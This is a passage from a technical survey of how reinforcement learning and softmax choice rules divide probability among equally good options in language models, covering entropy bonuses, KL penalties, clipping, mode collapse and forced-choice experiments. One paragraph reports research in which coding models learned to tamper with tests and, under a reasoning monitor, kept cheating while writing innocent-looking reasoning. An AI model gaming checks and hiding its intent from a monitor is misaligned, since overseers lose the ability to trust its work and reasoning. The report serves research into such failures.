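The theorem also requires the entropy bonus to be part of training. Raising the sampling temperature of a finished model isn't equivalent. Suppose training without a bonus has turned a reward advantage of 0.001 into a logit gap of 20. Had the advantage gone the other way, the gap might have been −20, and sampling at τ = 1 would reproduce that reversal nearly in full. Sampling smooths the step from logits to choices, but the step from rewards to logits happens in training. (A KL penalty can smooth that step too, with the reference policy in place of an even spread.)

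### Xu's experiments and readings of other work

Xu also reports three training runs on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that accepts images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each category had its own reward model. Xu's theory treats such a mixture as a single reward, a weighted average whose weights stay fixed when the reward models change.

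Model-1 and Model-2 differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model. For Model-3, Xu kept Model-1's reward models but removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu found that Model-1 performed very differently from each of the other two on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training distribution.

These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Xu doesn't state how large the modification to the reward model was and reports no repeat runs of an unchanged set-up, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some or all of the differences. Xu also didn't check whether the competing answers had nearly equal rewards. The 200 prompts lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where even a few examples might be expected to matter. Xu writes in the abstract that the experiments validate the framework,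 but acknowledges more accurately in an appendix on limitations that the framework lacks systematic empirical validation.

The rest of Xu's evidence comes from other researchers' findings, which Xu interprets after the fact. In one case, OpenAI researchers trained models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempts reached nearly 80%. When the researchers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the model still cheated to some extent but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. Xu interprets this as a discontinuous jump but admits that the size of the reward change is unknown. A simpler explanation is that undetected cheating earned more reward than honest failure, which a model can learn without any tie in value.

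Ties more naturally explain results that Xu takes from Fu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward ignored the constraints, so correct answers earned the same reward whether or not they met them. But a tie doesn't imply that compliance will fall, and comparing results before and after training can't show whether it fell abruptly.

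Xu's example of a deliberate tie-breaker is a reward used by Aggarwal and Welleck. It gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which the answer's length misses a requested target. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore reduces the reward by 0.3. That makes length a substantial second objective, which a model could learn to follow even when its options are not nearly equal.

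### The price in expected reward

A softmax agent's choice probabilities change smoothly with value, but as a result it sometimes takes the worse option. With two options and a value gap of Δ, its expected loss is the gap times the probability of choosing the worse option, Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)). This loss is zero at a tie, where the choice makes no difference, and negligible at a large gap, where the agent rarely errs. It peaks at 0.28τ when the gap is 1.28τ, where the agent picks the worse option 22% of the time.

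The formula for the value of a menu in Pitis's theorem bounds the expected loss from sampling among $n$ options instead of taking the best one. The menu's value, τ ln Σ exp($q_i$/τ), is at least as large as the best option's value, and it equals the expected value of the draw plus τ times the entropy. The expected loss is therefore at most τ times the entropy, which is at most τ ln $n$.

| τ | Largest shift in probability per 0.01 change in the gap | Worst expected loss, two options | Limit on expected loss, 50,000 options |
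|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 points | 0.28 | 10.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 points | 0.028 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 25 points | 0.0028 | 0.108 |

Halving the sensitivity doubles the worst-case loss, and no choice rule avoids this trade-off. If a rule splits ties evenly and its choice curve never rises faster than 1/(4τ), it chooses the better option at most 75% of the time at a gap of τ, so its worst-case loss is at least 0.25τ. Softmax has a worst-case loss of 0.28τ, close to this minimum, and the quadratic-cost rule achieves the minimum exactly.

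With many options, the best rule depends on how one measures smoothness. *Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) studies how smooth a rule can be if its expected loss must stay below some δ. Softmax meets this requirement with τ = δ/ln $n$. If smoothness means that the *ratios* between old and new probabilities stay small, the paper proves that no rule beats softmax by more than a constant factor, and that no rule smooth in this sense can always avoid options more than δ below the best.

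Such a guarantee is possible if only *differences* in probability matter. Epasto and colleagues construct a piecewise-linear rule that gives zero probability to every option more than δ below the best. For most ways of measuring the change in scores, the rule's sensitivity doesn't grow with the number of options. But the factor of ln $n$ returns for any rule if all the scores can change at once and we add up the changes in all the probabilities.

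### Large vocabularies and long answers

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound is 10.8τ per token. The largest possible expected loss is about 7.8τ, which occurs when one token leads 49,999 equal alternatives by 8.8τ. Trained language models rarely produce a distribution like this, because they give most of the vocabulary a negligible probability. The entropy form of the bound is more informative. If the entropy at a position is half a natural unit (0.72 bits), the expected loss there is at most 0.5τ, regardless of vocabulary size.

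But this loss is in logits, and we have to divide it by the choice scale, κ, to convert it to value. With two options at τ = 1 and no position premium, the worst-case loss in value is 0.28/κ. Using Buchanan and Foster's estimates, that is 0.19 units of fitted utility for Gemma and 7.1 for Llama. Llama's smaller κ also makes its choices less sensitive to a change in utility near a tie, so the same trade-off appears between models at a single temperature.

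In training, the size of the vocabulary has a more direct effect, because an entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading probability over every token, including absurd ones. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, bounds how far a model trained with the bonus can fall short of the best policy. One term of the bound, rewritten in terms of τ, is

$$\tau\,(L\ln n - \ln N),$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $n$ the size of the vocabulary and $N$ the number of optimal responses. For a 500-token answer, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a single optimal response, it comes to about 5,756τ. If the whole answer can earn at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless τ is below about 0.00017.

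The upper limit on the loss can be large even when the actual loss is small, so Shen also tested the bonus on an artificial task with 100,000 actions. The bonus improved results when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. In Shen's training runs on mathematics problems, an ordinary entropy bonus produced minimal gains. Shen's remedy computes the entropy over only the most probable tokens and adjusts the weight of the bonus during training. Shen reports that this consistently improved results over the baselines.

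Xu's stability theorem doesn't cover that remedy, because its proof relies on a bonus over all actions. The restricted bonus has a hard cut-off, so a token that crosses it enters or leaves the calculation abruptly.

### Sampling between tied plans

Small losses can accumulate when an agent makes many choices in a row. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor with an exit 10 steps away in either direction, so the two directions tie. A greedy agent breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as going right. After one step, the right exit is 9 steps away and the left exit is 11, so the agent keeps going right and leaves after 10 steps in total.

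An agent that picks a direction at random at every step takes 100 steps on average to get from the centre to an exit. Let $T(k)$ be the expected number of steps from a position $k$ steps off centre. Then $T(k) = 1 + \tfrac12 T(k-1) + \tfrac12 T(k+1)$, with $T = 0$ at both exits, so $T(k) = 100 - k^2$.

A softmax agent can come close to this. Suppose reaching either exit gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the agent applies softmax to the optimal action values. Once the agent is off centre, a step back delays the exit by two steps, which lowers the discounted return by just under 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the agent therefore steps towards the nearer exit only about 55% of the time. It takes 59 steps on average to exit, about 24 of them back towards the middle, compared with 13 steps at τ = 0.01.

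An agent trained with Xu's entropy bonus at τ = 0.1 would do even worse. Each even choice between left and right earns it a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.069. With discounting, these bonuses can add up to 6.9, far more than the exit is worth, so the agent would turn back whenever it came near an exit. Over many steps, the limit on the loss rises from τ ln $n$ to τ ln $n$/(1−γ), the same factor of 100 that magnified small changes in reward.

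Sampling between *exact* ties is safer. In a discounted task, any policy that picks only from the argmax set in every state is optimal, however it divides its choices within the set. In the discounted corridor, only the first choice is an exact tie. The later choices are near ties, and the agent wanders because it treats them as exact.

The guarantee also assumes that each choice takes account of the earlier ones. Suppose a job has two steps, and each can be done by either of two methods. The job earns 1 if both steps use the same method and 0 otherwise. An agent that samples a method for the first step and remembers it faces no tie at the second, so it always earns 1. If two programs each handle one step and sample without communicating, they choose different methods half the time. With ten steps and ten programs, they all choose the same method only once in 512 attempts on average. Greedy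 programs with the same tie-breaking rule would agree every time.

A language model writing a single answer is usually in the position of the agent that remembers, because each sampled token joins the context for the next. If it starts with British spelling, it becomes more likely to continue with it. Several copies of the model writing parts of one program in parallel don't have each other's choices in context. One copy may name a field "user_id" and another "userId", and the parts then won't work together, although either name would have worked if every copy had used it.

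Choosing at random can also help an agent, as it does in Sutton and Barto's short corridor. Greedy choice can fail in the longer corridor too if there is no discounting. The exit then gives the same reward whenever the agent arrives, so all moves have equal value at every position. A greedy agent that breaks ties by going right at one position and left at the next will move back and forth between the two forever, while an agent that picks at random eventually gets out.

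## Training experiments: what reinforcement learning does to equally good options

In the corridor examples, the agent's choice rule was given, and the question was how it handled a tie. In a trained system, training sets the choice probabilities, but a reward that treats two options alike doesn't determine how to divide probability between them. The split depends on the other terms in the training objective, how the algorithm updates the network, and which options it happens to sample during training.

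### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers often train language models to maximise expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning, and β is the weight of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Let $G(y) = p_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $R$ and substituting it into the objective gives β ln $Z$ minus β times the KL divergence of $p$ from $G$. That divergence is zero when $p = G$ and positive otherwise, so $G$ is the only optimum. The odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ are then

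$$\frac{G(a)}{G(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp(\Delta/\beta),$$

where Δ is the reward of $a$ minus the reward of $b$. This is softmax over rewards with β as the temperature, except that each answer starts with a head start equal to its log-probability under the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer nine times the probability of another. If both receive the same reward, the optimal odds are still 9 to 1, whatever the value of β. To make the two equally likely, the less probable answer needs a reward advantage of β ln 9, or about 2.2β. That is 0.22 at β = 0.1 and 0.0022 at β = 0.001.

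*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of its possible good answers, is often the optimal result under the objective. The paper identifies two causes. The first is that the exponential magnifies small reward differences. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers with equal reference probability makes the better one about 10⁴³ times more probable. The second is that equal rewards never raise the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. Lowering β doesn't help, because β cancels out of the formula when rewards are equal.

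When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which answer ends up more probable. In one small simulation, an answer with a reward of 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and an answer with a reward of 1.0 has −5.95. The two should be equally probable when β equals the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated policy switches to the higher-reward answer as β falls from 0.15 to 0.10.

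*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives a seemingly opposite result, that a KL penalty or an entropy bonus prevents mode collapse. But the proof shows only that every option keeps a probability above zero. An option with odds of 1 to 10⁴³ meets that condition, yet in practice it will never be sampled.

GX-Chen and colleagues' argument is stronger for small differences in reward than for equal rewards. A small difference can turn a varied reference policy into a nearly deterministic one. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference policy. The revised version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), names equal verifiable rewards as a setting in which the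 target tends to concentrate on one region. That holds if the reference policy was already concentrated there, as it may well have been. But if a model becomes less varied among equally rewarded answers during training, the formula for the optimal policy can't explain the change.

As an example, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer in the right format received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually the 1 that the original model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the original odds, so something in the training process must have caused the shift to a single number.

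### Changing the reward to level the odds

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA, which applies the 2.2β calculation to every good answer. In each batch, the algorithm finds the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold and picks the one most probable under the reference policy as its anchor. Every other good answer receives the anchor's reward plus β times the difference between the anchor's log-probability and its own. An answer one-ninth as probable as the anchor therefore gets 2.2β more than the anchor's reward. Bad answers keep their original rewards. At the new optimum, all the good answers are equally probable.

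In the task with 1 and 2, many MARA runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often while still getting the format right. The gains were smaller on less artificial tasks. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and scored it with a reward model that wasn't used in training. The better of two MARA variants scored 1.60 and gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt. GRPO, a standard training algorithm, scored 1.32 and gave 3.96. Both differences are a little under two standard errors if the measurements are treated as independent. On a measure of diversity in meaning, neither MARA variant beat the untrained model or clearly beat the standard methods.

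For drug discovery, the researchers added MARA to REINVENT, an established method for training models that generate molecules as text. The number of unique high-scoring molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on the SYNTH task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the harder ALL-AMIDE task. Both gains were about 4%, over five runs each.

MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so, like softmax, it gives more probability to a solution with many possible wordings than to one with few. At its theoretical optimum, it also gives a rambling correct answer the same probability as a concise one. Training may never get near that optimum, because the algorithm adjusts only answers that the model samples. The task with two possible integers avoids the paraphrase problem because it has hardly any alternative wordings.

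### What plain policy gradient does to a tie

To see how training could move a model away from the reference odds, one has to follow the updates. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, do this for the simplest case, a softmax policy at τ = 1 that picks one of several outcomes and has no KL penalty. The expected reward is $J = \sum_k p_k r_k$. Raising logit $z_i$ raises $p_i$ and lowers every other probability in proportion, so

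$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i,$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward and $a_i$, the *advantage*, is how far option $i$ exceeds it. If training follows this gradient continuously, the log-odds between two options change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because a policy learns about an option only as often as it samples it. When two options have the same positive advantage, the more probable one therefore receives the larger update, and its lead in probability grows. The equation is right, but Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that the odds grow exponentially, that collapse onto one outcome is unavoidable, and that all this holds whether or not the rewards are equal.

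If every option earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and training doesn't change the policy, even if it already strongly favors one option. The policy can collapse onto one of several tied options only if there is also a worse option, which gives the tied options a positive advantage.

Suppose two options earn 1, a third earns 0, and the third has probability $q$. The average reward is 1 − $q$, so both good options have advantage $q$ and their log-odds change at the rate $(p_1 - p_2)q$. The lead does feed on itself, but only while the policy still makes mistakes. Working out the change in $q$ from the same gradient gives

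$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -q^2\left[(1-q)^2 + p_1^2 + p_2^2\right].$$

Once $q$ is small, the bracket lies between 1.5 and 2, so $q$ falls roughly as $1/t$. The log-odds then grow at a rate proportional to $1/t$, so the odds grow as a power of $t$. When one option dominates, that power is 1/2, and training has to run a hundred times as long to multiply the odds by ten.

The odds at a given accuracy can be calculated exactly. Each good option's logit rises at a rate proportional to that option's probability, so exp(−$z_2$) − exp(−$z_1$) stays constant during training. For a policy that starts out right half the time, this gives the following odds between the two good options.

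| Odds at the start | Odds at 99% correct | Odds at 99.99% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1.2 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 80 to 1 | about 800 to 1 |

So Sinha and colleagues have found a real effect, and a large one. A model that begins with a 9-to-1 preference between two equally good solutions can reach 80 to 1 just by learning to avoid the wrong answer. An exactly even split survives in the calculation but is unstable, because any small lead grows. (Some algorithms divide all advantages by their standard deviation. In this simple case that changes the speed of training but not its path, so the table still applies.)

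Other update rules treat the tie differently. *Natural policy gradient* multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of a constant times its reward, then rescales. The log-odds between two options therefore grow linearly with their reward difference, as Sinha and colleagues describe in their abstract. The odds grow exponentially when the rewards differ and stay the same when the rewards are equal, whatever the accuracy.

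An entropy bonus of weight τ evens out a tie. With odds of 9 to 1 and few mistakes left, it narrows the log-odds at a rate of about 0.4τ, while the reward widens them at 0.8$q$, where $q$ is the error rate. The bonus therefore has the larger effect once $q$ falls below about τ/2, and the final policy splits tied options equally. A KL penalty works similarly but moves the odds towards those of the reference policy. Sinha and colleagues write that such terms only oppose the collapse and soften it, but for exact ties they also change the final policy.

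A theorem that policy gradient converges to the best arm of a slot-machine problem has to assume that only one arm is best. If several arms tie for best, the theorem can guarantee only that their combined probability approaches 1. In the three-arm example this happens at the usual 1/$t$ rate, and reward alone doesn't show that the odds between the two best arms are changing.

### Drift from sampling

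Real training samples some answers, scores them and updates on those rather than following the average gradient, so its updates vary randomly even where the average update is zero. Suppose two options always earn a reward of 1 and the algorithm doesn't subtract the average reward. Each sample of option 1 moves the logit gap by 2η$p_2$ in favour of option 1, where η is the learning rate, and each sample of option 2 moves it by 2η$p_1$ the other way. Weighted by how often they happen, the two movements cancel exactly.

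But each run is a random walk. At η = 0.1 and even odds, each sample shifts the gap by 0.1 in one direction or the other. After a hundred samples, a typical run has a gap of nearly 1, or a split of about 70/30. A run that becomes lopsided also tends to stay that way for a while. At 99 to 1, nearly every sample is the favourite and moves the gap by only 0.002. A sample of the other option moves it back by about 0.2, but this happens only about once in a hundred samples.

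*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports simulations of a similar process, with two options and rewards unrelated to the choice. In ten runs from each starting policy, entropy rose only when the starting policy was sufficiently skewed. For small steps of the plain update described here, a calculation shows that entropy falls on average when the favourite has less than about 82% of the probability and rises when it has more. Noise alone therefore makes an even policy skewed and an extreme one a little less extreme on average.

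Subtracting the average reward removes this noise when every answer earns the same reward. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses each answer's reward minus the group's average as its advantage, so a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. When a group has both correct and incorrect answers, chance still affects which correct solutions are reinforced. If a correct solution has a probability of 2% and each group has 16 answers, the solution is missing from 72% of groups, and in those groups only other correct solutions can be directly reinforced.

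### Dividing the reward by popularity

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, removes the factor $p_i$ from the update by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. It treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at the rate $r_i - p_i\sum_k r_k$. If two outcomes have equal rewards, the logit of the more probable one grows more slowly until their probabilities are equal. In general, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

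Making each outcome's probability proportional to its reward is a different goal from maximising reward. An outcome worth 1.0 ends up only twice as probable as one worth 0.5, and many mediocre outcomes can together be more probable than a good one. This problem disappears when rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, because the policy then spreads evenly over the correct outcomes. Someone still has to define what counts as one outcome, as in nested logit.

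The algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency within the group and sets a floor on that estimate so that rare outcomes don't produce enormous rewards. Sinha and colleagues illustrated it with a grid that has two exits with the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both exits early in training but ended up choosing the 35-path exit almost 100% of the time. A policy that chose evenly among the paths would have reached that exit 83% of the time, so the number of paths explains only part of the preference. IPS-GRPO chose the two exits at comparable rates.

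Another experiment trained Gemma 3 (4B) on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles whose valid answers are all known. The score is the share of those answers that repeated sampling finds.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These effects are much larger than MARA's, though they depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the score ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and floor. The headline figure is the highest of these scores, and even the lowest was slightly above plain GRPO's.

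The molecule results are harder to interpret. On ALL-AMIDE, Sinha and colleagues report that IPS-GRPO found 1,478 high-scoring molecules within 5,000 evaluations, while the baseline, REINVENT, found one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task of the same name, REINVENT found its first hundred after about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ in some important way, and because the baseline failed almost completely, the comparison is weak evidence for IPS-GRPO. On SYNTH, where the baseline worked normally, IPS-GRPO raised the number of molecules found from 5,695 to 7,371.

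### Clipping favours the leader even when rewards are random

GRPO and its predecessor PPO also *clip* their updates, which affects ties. They reuse each batch of sampled answers for several updates, and clipping is meant to keep the policy from moving too far. With the usual limits of 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in a well-rewarded answer once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a badly rewarded answer once it has fallen by 20%.

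The limits affect common and rare tokens differently. The upper limit never stops a token with a probability of 90%, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%, but a token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens but not the most likely one, which lowers entropy. The lower limit restricts how far rare tokens can fall, which raises entropy.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping has these effects when one token holds most of the probability, as is usual in language models. In a Qwen model they examined, the top token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps.

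To isolate the effect of clipping, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with random rewards, so that every answer had the same expected reward. With both clipping limits at 0.2, entropy still fell, as it did for Llama and Olmo models. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy further, and tightening the lower limit raised it. When training started from random weights, which give a nearly uniform policy, entropy stayed roughly constant. Clipping therefore strengthens a model's existing preferences but doesn't create new ones.

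The proofs assume simplified updates, so Park and colleagues also tested the optimiser that developers use. They copied a partly trained model and trained the copies on the same next batch with different clipping settings. In that single update, the upper clipping limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005. These effects are small per step, but training takes hundreds of steps.

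Loosening the upper limit is a simple countermeasure. In mathematics training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing it raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average single-attempt accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). *Learning on the Job* (2025) found that raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.28 stopped the fall in entropy when Qwen3-8B trained on programming problems, and test accuracy improved greatly. But more entropy isn't always better. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports worse mathematical reasoning both when entropy collapsed and when it grew unchecked.

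### Solution collapse under verifiable rewards

The studies of clipping measure entropy over tokens, which mixes differences in wording with differences in substance. For equally good options, the relevant measure is how a model divides its correct answers among distinct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark for this. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0. ModeBench has five kinds of problem, including graph colouring, Python programming and meal planning. Its checker reports whether an answer is correct and which solution it represents.

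Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, $1-\sum_c q_c^2$, where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. An even split between two solutions gives 0.5, and a 9-to-1 split gives 0.18. Unlike a count of distinct correct solutions, this probability doesn't rise merely because the model is right more often.

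The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five kinds of problem, with five runs per combination. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, the number was as low as 22. Every correct solution earned the same reward, so the training dynamics can explain this fall but the KL-regularised optimum can't. d'Aliberti and colleagues reach the same view in their own analysis. Binary rewards don't favour concentration by themselves, but the model seldom samples a solution that has become rare, so almost nothing raises its probability again.

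Large commercial models are even more concentrated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. The eight answers to each problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colourings. In 512 answers to a typical Python problem, the model found between one and four of the several hundred known solutions. These figures don't show that reinforcement learning was the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI can test the model from before that training. A model that reasons before it answers may also follow a convention, such as always starting with the first colour on the list, which would hide any tie between the options.

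#### Diversity against correctness as β varies

A stronger KL penalty should keep a model closer to the variety of its reference policy. To test how this affects performance, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a range of values of β, the strength of the penalty. As β rose, the model kept more of its diversity but solved fewer problems within eight attempts.

At the exact optimum there would be hardly any such trade-off. The optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds times exp(1/β). If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 94% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.96% at β = 0.1, and it divides its probability among the correct solutions in the same proportions in both cases. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches Dymetman's *filtered model*, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

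Dymetman argues that theory and practice differ because a real network usually can't represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only produce an imperfect policy. When β is small, a gain of a few percentage points in accuracy outweighs nearly any loss of variety. His toy example has five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and divides probability among the correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. By his formula, the second policy scores better on the training objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

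This mechanism and the feedback from sampling could both contribute to the trade-off in ModeBench, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Other penalties may work better than the usual one. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that penalties that keep referring back to the initial model's answers preserved a broad range of solutions on mathematics and database queries, and raised accuracy for both single and repeated attempts.

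d'Aliberti and colleagues' own remedy is to store one example of each correct solution that the model has found and to keep training on all of them equally. A solution that appeared once gets as much practice as one that appeared a thousand times. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding this to a recent algorithm called MaxRL gave a rate of success within eight attempts 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, and 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. On average it also beat the KL penalty at equal diversity. On Python and meal planning, however, the penalty did better, because the reference model was already varied there. Replay can preserve only the solutions that the model has found at least once.

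#### Strategies that are almost equally good

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, argue that GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate each problem's probability on one "strategy", meaning a group of answers that training updates make more or less likely together. They also argue that good accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies, so accuracy eventually drops suddenly when too few remain. They observed such drops in Qwen and Phi models under five training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

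It is doubtful that concentration generally leads to failure. In ModeBench, accuracy held or improved as diversity fell, and GPT-5.6 Sol is almost perfectly accurate while nearly always repeating itself. However, the two teams define their categories differently, and a model could lose flexible methods of reasoning without any change in the variety of its final answers.

Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent concentration if the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough multiple of β. The theorem doesn't cover exact ties, where the difference is zero, but near ties can easily meet its condition. Suppose two methods succeed 90% and 89% of the time and the reference policy uses them equally. With those success rates as fixed rewards, the optimal policy favors the better method by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.01 and by 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.001.

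Whether that calculation is right depends on what the model can control. If it can learn to avoid the particular attempts that fail, the optimum keeps nearly all the successful attempts of both methods and favors the better method by only 90 to 89. If the failures are unpredictable, the model can improve only by switching methods, and a one-point difference in reliability is enough for the better method to dominate.

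## Forced-choice experiments: measuring choice noise in language models

Training leaves a language model with some logit gap between any two options, and nobody can work out that gap from the rewards alone. Experimenters measure it by making the model choose between labelled options on a long series of menus and recording how its choices change as the options move further apart. Buchanan and Foster did this with twelve models and thousands of menus of investment portfolios.

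### The portfolio menus

Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies around its average). It ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice. Expected returns run from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Seven of the models have public weights, and the other five are closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main experiment, none of them reasons before answering. Every menu used to estimate κ appears twice, with the portfolios' labels swapped the second time.

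To get a value gap, Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, at

$$V = \mu - \rho\,(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

where ρ is the model's aversion to risk. $V$ is therefore in percentage points of return. Take a portfolio that offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another that offers 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. With the fitted ρ of Alibaba's Qwen3 (14B), 0.0033, they are worth 4.6 and 10.2. With Ministral's ρ of 0.0114, they are worth 3.6 and 5.8. The same menu has a value gap of 5.6 for one model and 2.2 for the other. Since ρ comes from the same choices as κ, these value gaps are only as good as the formula for $V$.

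### Estimating κ with and without the logits

For a model with public weights, the estimate takes four steps.

1. Run the model once on the menu and once on its swapped version, and read the A-minus-B logit gap each time. This needs no sampling.
2. Take half the difference between the two gaps. Anything that favours label A equally in both versions cancels out.
3. Regress this corrected gap on the difference in μ and the difference in μ² + σ² across all 680 menus, with no constant term.
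4. The coefficient on μ is κ. The other coefficient equals −κρ, so dividing it by −κ gives ρ.

Buchanan and Foster showed each closed model 400 menus in both orders, collected 20 answers per presentation and fitted a logistic curve to the share of A answers. At τ = 1, the slope of that curve is κ.

The two estimates of κ aren't quite comparable. On some menus, a model's logit gap is well above or below what the formula for $V$ predicts. In a regression on logits, these deviations add scatter but needn't bias the slope. In a logistic regression on answers, they make the choice curve look flatter than the model's own softmax. If the deviations had a standard deviation of 2 logits, for example, the fitted κ would be about a third too low. So some of the difference between open and closed models may come from the different estimation methods.

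### How much κ varies

The estimates run from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 1.482 for Gemma 4 (31B), with the closed models between 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 1.04 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). To choose the better portfolio 90% of the time, Gemma needs a value gap of 1.5 units and Llama needs a gap of 57, far larger than any in the menus. If two equally risky portfolios return 18% and 2%, Llama's fitted curve predicts only a 62% chance of choosing the better one.

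The standard errors on these figures are small, at 0.008 for Gemma and 0.002 for Llama, but they don't account for changes in the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight estimates with two other phrasings of the question. Gemma's κ ranged from 1.16 to 1.48, Llama's from 0.020 to 0.039, and Qwen3 (8B)'s from 0.19 to 0.33.

The estimate of κ also depends on how the menus are chosen. The main estimates use menus selected for statistical efficiency, which tend to contain portfolios that lie far apart. With randomly drawn menus, κ was higher for all seven open-weight models, rising from 1.48 to 2.03 for Gemma and from 0.63 to 0.87 for Qwen3 (14B). A likely explanation is that the logit gap grows less than proportionally with the value gap, so the slope is steeper near a tie than it is on average. If so, a κ estimated from widely separated options understates the model's sensitivity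 to value differences between nearly equal options.

### Identical options

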